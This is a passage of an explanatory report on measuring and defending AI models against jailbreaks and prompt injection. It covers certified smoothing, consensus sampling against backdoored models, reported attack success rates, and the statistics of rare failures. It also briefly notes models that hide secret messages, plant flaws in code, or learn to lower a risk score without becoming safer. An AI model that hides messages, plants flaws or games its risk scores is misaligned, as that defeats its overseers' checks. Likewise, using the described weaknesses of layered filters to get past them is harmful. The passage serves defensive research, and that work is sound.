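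If the hypothesis is right, inference compute cannot replace adversarial training, and each works better when a developer uses both. A developer can test this by measuring attack success at several reasoning levels before and after a small amount of adversarial training. If more reasoning has no effect on attack success before the training but lowers it afterwards, the model was probably misreading the input.

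### Voting over altered inputs

A defender can also make randomly altered copies of the input, run the model on each and take a vote. For pictures, the best-known method is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how much protection such a vote guarantees.

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a particular answer on a noisy copy of the original picture, with p above one half. An attacker now moves the picture by a distance r before the defender adds the noise. Of all classifiers with this value of p, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls to

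Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/s),

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in the calculation of distances to errors. This stays above one half as long as

r < s·Φ^(−1)(p).

No change to the picture within this distance can alter the answer that the vote converges to. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds for any classifier, even against an attacker who has unlimited attempts and knows the system fully.

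The defender cannot know p exactly and has to estimate it from repeated runs. If all n runs agree, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the distance this bound certifies.

| Runs, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81s |
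| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.35s |

Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to a million less than doubles the certified distance. Adding more noise increases the distance faster, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, which lowers p.

This vote can correct some errors that repeated runs on the same input cannot. If the classifier is always wrong at one point but right at most points nearby, it classifies most of the noisy copies correctly. Random self-reduction corrects such errors for every input, whereas smoothing fails if the classifier is wrong at most nearby points. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too. It also doesn't cover changes larger than the certified distance or attacks that change something else. As Zaremba and colleagues note, the defender has to choose the alterations with the possible attacks in mind.

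Words are not numbers to which one can add a little noise. A text version of the method can instead show the model a random selection of m words from a prompt of n words and hide the rest. If the attacker has replaced r words, the selection contains none of them with probability

(n−r choose m)/(n choose m).

In those cases the model's input is exactly what it would have been without the attack, so the attack can reduce the right answer's share of the votes by at most one minus the probability of those cases.

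With 10 of 100 words visible, replacing three words can take away at most 27 percentage points, so the vote is safe if the right answer had more than 77% before the attack. Replacing six words can take away 48 points. Replacing seven can take away more than half of the votes, so no certificate is possible. If half or more of the words are visible, replacing even one word makes a certificate impossible. A model given a tenth of a prompt may still recognise the topic, but it can rarely answer a detailed question about the prompt.

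SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and returns a reply consistent with the majority. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. This assumption fits attacks that depend on an exact string, but a persuasive request in ordinary language still works with a few spelling mistakes.

Paraphrasing the prompt changes more of it but offers no comparable certificate. According to earlier work that Zaremba and colleagues cite, paraphrasing can make the model less accurate, and an attacker may find a prompt whose paraphrase is the original attack. All the text certificates hold only if the attacker changes a limited part of an otherwise fixed prompt, but in a chat the attacker usually writes the whole message.

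### Consensus sampling

Another approach compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harms that inspection may miss, such as a hidden flaw in a long program or a secret message in a picture. The system has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then works as follows:

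1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again, and give no answer after R rejections.

With two models and s = 1, the system always accepts an output if both models give it the same probability. If one model is a million times as likely as the other to write a certain program, the system accepts that program with a probability of about two in a million. It therefore almost never accepts an output that only one model would produce, even if the output looks harmless.

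Let f(y) be the average probability of y over all models, and g(y) the average of the s smallest values. One round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). For any set of unsafe outputs, the total of g is at most the average risk of any s models, including the s safest. With up to R rounds, the union bound gives

Pr[unsafe output] ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

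This holds for every prompt and every definition of an unsafe output, even if the unsafe models cooperate. However, the system gives no answer with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. For two models and s = 1, Z is their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

More rounds reduce abstention but can increase the risk by at most a factor of 1/Z. The table shows the effect for different overlaps when the system may abstain at most 1% of the time.

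| Overlap Z | Rounds needed | Largest increase in risk | Bound if the safer model's risk is 5% | Bound if it is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 2 times | 10% | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 44 | 10 times | 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 459 | 100 times | none | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 10,000 times | none | 1 in 100,000 |

The guarantee is therefore useful only if some model's risk is already tiny. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) said that current models might have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and that a bound ten times as high would not be very useful. But an aligned model should be extremely unlikely to hide a secret message or plant a flaw in a program by chance. Consensus sampling protects a user who has some very safe models but cannot tell which they are. Unlike a majority vote, it does not reduce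 the error below that of its best members.

Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the k models. But a single jailbreak often works on many models, and then even the s safest have a high risk.

The method also needs models whose outputs overlap. Two harmless models may word the same answer differently, and the overlap can only shrink as answers get longer. When the models overlap too little, the method abstains often, though with s = 1 a single hostile model can also cause frequent abstention. If most of the models are safe, the bound on abstention depends only on how much the safe models overlap. The limits also apply to each response separately. One response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, which is four bits for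 R = 15, but a million responses could leak four million bits.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excludes models that seem unsafe for the task. The paper claims to prove a risk threshold that the user can control. The variant still assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones, so a jailbreak that works on most of the models would remain a problem.

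### Attack rates for deployed models

Recent models resist attacks much better than o1 did, but developers and testers report success rates for very different budgets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of queries on which the model withstood instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacker was an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models. The figure was 99.99% for users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

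These rates are averages per query. If every query had the same independent 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries and an 88% chance in 1,000. At the older rate of 3.77%, the chance in 100 queries would be 98%.

For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that corresponds to pass^k, with the attacker's budget as k. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers not used in training. It ran the jailbreak tests without the finished product's classifiers and other safeguards, so harmful replies should be harder to obtain from the product. OpenAI attributes the gains mainly to training, so the results do not show how much of them came from longer reasoning.

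Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several developers, published its own comparison in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often an attacker allowed up to 15 attacks succeeded by hiding instructions in content the model processed. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps control of the findings.

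Testing with 15 attacks doesn't show how well the best model would resist a more persistent attacker. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, an attack success rate of 2.3% after 15 attempts would rise to about 79% after 1,000. But if the attacks always succeeded on 2.3% of the scenarios and never on the others, the rate would stay at 2.3%. Reporting the success rate after 1, 5 and 15 attempts would help distinguish these cases.

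Single-prompt tests can also misrank models' resistance to attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from a few percent on single prompts to almost 25% on multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all the models on multi-turn attacks, about 8%.

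In the same test, Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 88% of the multi-turn attacks with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on roughly halved the failure rate, which remained above 40%.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI compared four models by trying to get their help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers tried up to 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and up to 500 assembled with expert guidance on each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

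| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The lower bound of $14,200 comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what someone would pay for one.

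If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The building blocks in the test can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, so up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a determined attacker would use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore says that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify that a model is secure.

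Timm and colleagues recommend layered protection, such as separate filters on the input, the reasoning and the output. Like several reviewers of one document, the layers help less if they tend to miss the same things, and an attacker will look for inputs that get past all of them. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that companies can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but anyone refused by those models can still try a weaker one.

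Longer tests by specialists have been less reassuring. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, although the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. A model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks. This fits the view that robustness depends on specific work by the developer and does not simply follow from general ability.

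In March 2026, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He counted adversarial robustness among the problems not fully solved, and he thought models were "still far from the standards of reliability and security" that high-stakes uses require. The graphs illustrate his intuitions rather than measured data.

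GPT-6 Astra appeared six months later, and its failure rate of 0.21% per query is about one eighteenth of the earlier figure. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million attempts would take a failure rate of about one in 100 million, roughly 200,000 times lower than Astra's.

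## Showing that an error rate is very small

To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in 100 million attempts, a developer would have to run about 300 million attempts without a failure. Confirming a very low error rate δ can be much harder than achieving it, because the number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, while the number of votes needed grows only in proportion to log(1/δ).

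### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability δ on each of n independent trials, it completes all of them without an error with probability (1 − δ)^n, which is close to e^(−nδ). This probability falls to 5% when nδ = ln 20, or about 3. If the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 such tests would finish without an error. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which says that n trials without an error put the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without an error.

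A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the original bound, because the repaired system is a new one and its trial count restarts at zero. Trying many versions also weakens the evidence. If a developer tests 20 versions that all have an error rate of exactly 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass without an error. The bound also depends on the grader detecting every error. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

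MAKER, the system that voted on every move of the Tower of Hanoi, made 1,048,575 moves without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate per move after voting is below 2.9 in a million. If 0.1% of replies are wrong on every step, the formula for the vote gives an error rate of about one in a billion, nearly 3,000 times lower than the bound from the run. That estimate depends on the assumption that no step is much harder than the others, but the step that took 18 votes is evidence that at least one was.

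The bound is calculated by treating the moves as independent trials, and it applies only to this puzzle, model and prompt. It also doesn't establish how often the whole task would succeed, since at an error rate of 2.9 in a million per move, only one run in 20 would be free of errors.

### The debate on life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this target as an example of how safety-critical fields limit severe failures. Confirming that rate with the rule of three would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

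Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Redundancy does not solve the problem. The failure rates of separately written programs can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently, and confirming this at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

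Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record says about the future. If every error rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then after n clean trials the next m will also be clean with probability

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = n, this is about one half, so after a million clean trials there is only an even chance that the next million will also be clean. Anyone confident of a much longer clean period must have had strong reasons for that confidence before the test began.

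Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including formal proofs, experience with similar systems, a careful development process and redundant designs. Each can add confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that even together they fall far short of supporting a failure rate of one in a billion. They preferred to require less reliability from the software. If a simple backup takes over when the program fails, it may be enough for the program to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, which 30,000 tests without a failure can show.

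Butler worked on mathematical proofs of designs. Such a proof can rule out a type of error on every input, while testing covers only a sample of inputs. Because the error bound of the Miller–Rabin test has been proved, nobody has to run the test millions of times to trust the bound. A proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification or in the assumptions about the hardware.

### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

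With importance sampling, a tester can use n tests to estimate an error rate far below 1/n. The tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. The weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the normal probability of the input x and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every input that causes failures.

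For example, suppose all failures come from one kind of input, which normally appears once in a million inputs and causes a failure half the time. In a test of 1,000 inputs where this kind makes up 10%, about 50 failures occur. Each has weight 0.000001/0.1, or one in 100,000, so the estimated failure rate is 50/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need millions of trials to see a few failures. But if the tester doesn't know about this kind of input and the test contains none of it, the estimate is zero.

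Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods of estimating how often random input text would make a particular token the model's most likely next one. They tested models with one, two or four layers. They knew from 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input that the true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

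Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs that favoured the token. A third, recombination, did not need to find such an input. For each of n inputs, it recorded the network's internal values just before the output and split the record into two uncorrelated parts. It then recombined the parts into n² artificial records and counted how many would produce the token. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than the best constant guess.

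Before scoring the estimates, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they need not be.

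Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It estimates how often the token comes within some distance of being the most likely, then, among those cases, how often it comes closer still, and so on. Thirty stages that each succeed half the time give a probability of about one in a billion. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombination, but varied more from token to token. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, recombination scored better because it usually erred on the high side, which is safer for someone deciding whether to release a model.

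All of these tests used tiny models and single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often larger models give harmful replies to a particular request. They sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

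The comparison cannot confirm much lower estimates, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful reply at those rates. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful replies was 5 in a trillion, but for a rewording with the same meaning it was 0.15%. Even if the first figure is far too low, a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies.

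### Forecasting from the riskiest test questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on each query, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

This score rises with p but spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

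If one query in 100 scores above −1.5 (p = 1.1%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1 (p = 6.6%), each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the highest expected score. For 100,000 queries, the line predicts a highest score of 0 (p = 37%). The test would have shown the risk of a query that often succeeds, even though none of the tested queries did.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about dangerous substances. For the riskiest query in the larger set, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across the misuse tests, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very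 large.

The small and large sets in these experiments came from the same source, and the large set was at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

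They show that this happens when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If such prompts make up 0.32% of all prompts, a test of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts cannot predict how the model will behave on the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password, and a gentler form of it reduced the error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The training still needs examples of the rare inputs, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

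### When error rates can be multiplied

Suppose that a system has one filter on requests and another on replies, and that each misses one attack in 1,000. It is tempting to conclude that both miss one in a million. The correct formula is

Pr[both miss] = Pr[the first misses] × Pr[the second misses, given that the first missed].

If the first filter misses one attack in 1,000 and the second misses 10% of those, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates is correct only if attacks that get past the first filter are no more likely than other attacks to get past the second.

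Measuring the conditional rate also takes many trials. Showing that the second filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the attacks that get past the first requires about 3,000 such attacks, all of which it must catch. Collecting that many from ordinary attacks takes about 3 million attempts, as many as testing both filters together. Splitting the test saves money if the first filter is cheap to run, because the second has to examine only the attacks that get through.

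Checking three layers in pairs is not enough to show that all three fail independently. Each layer could fail one time in 1,000, and each pair could fail together one time in a million, as independence predicts. But if the third layer fails whenever the other two do, all three would fail together one time in a million instead of one in a billion.

Multiplying error rates is safe when fresh random numbers cause the failures, as with separate samples on a single question, but not when the rates are averages over many questions, because the samples tend to fail on the same hard questions.

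Bev Littlewood and John Rushby described another safe case in 2012, for a complex system with a simple backup that may be perfect. Suppose the main system fails on one input in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on the input, so the probability that both fail on an input is at most one in 100,000. The two figures may still be wrong for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the specification.

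### Whether agents became more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in ordinary use, without attackers, with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy remains when the researchers reword the instructions, change the data format or make its tools fail.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
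- Safety covers how often it breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how severe the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, in addition to the tests with changed conditions.

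Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied between runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but simply rewording the prompt could still change the outcome.

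Part of this gap arises because the metrics measure reliability separately from accuracy. The consistency of results on one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1. If it improves until it succeeds 60% of the time, its score drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer the improved agent. The low scores do show that the outcome of many tasks is still uncertain, which matters to anyone who cannot check the result.

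The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* cites the study's appendix, which reports that GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. A small benchmark is enough to detect rates this high, but it could not confirm a very low rate, because five runs of the same task are not five independent tasks. Even if an agent completed all 26 customer-service tasks without a failure, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

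### From familiar conditions to new ones

Participants in a 2026 debate on LessWrong disagreed about how useful the methods of high-reliability engineering are for AI. One side argued that the engineers of a spacecraft sensor know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters, and understand it well enough to predict how it will behave in conditions they cannot test. Nobody can write such a specification for an AI system that would found and run a company for years, and nobody can safely test such a system beforehand in all the conditions it would eventually meet.

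In this view, a success rate measured in familiar conditions doesn't show whether a system will be reliable in new ones. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track may fail almost every time in cold rain. Language models might succeed 99.99% of the time on a specific task in a specific situation, but jailbreaks show that unusual inputs can still make them fail.

The other side replied that narrow guarantees are still worth having. Showing that a single model call resists certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time could be a substantial part of the solution, even though it would not make every larger system safe, just as vehicle engineering doesn't solve every problem that cars cause. Another participant suggested specifying only the outcomes that must never happen and the conditions that could lead to them, instead of everything the system should do. The first side answered that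 nobody yet knows how to guarantee even a rule such as "don't break the law" in new situations.

Even if a system almost never fails on familiar inputs, a small share of unfamiliar ones can make its overall failure rate much higher. Suppose it fails on one familiar input in a million, but 0.1% of its inputs are of a new kind on which it fails 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate measured on familiar inputs, and no number of tests on familiar inputs would reveal this.

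The narrow guarantee becomes much more useful if the system can recognise unfamiliar inputs and refuse to act on them. In this example, catching 99% of the new inputs would lower the overall failure rate to about two in a million. For the Tower of Hanoi, a short program can check whether a position is legal before the model receives it. For open-ended requests, the check would probably need another model, and someone would have to measure that model's error rate on inputs that nobody has thought of yet.
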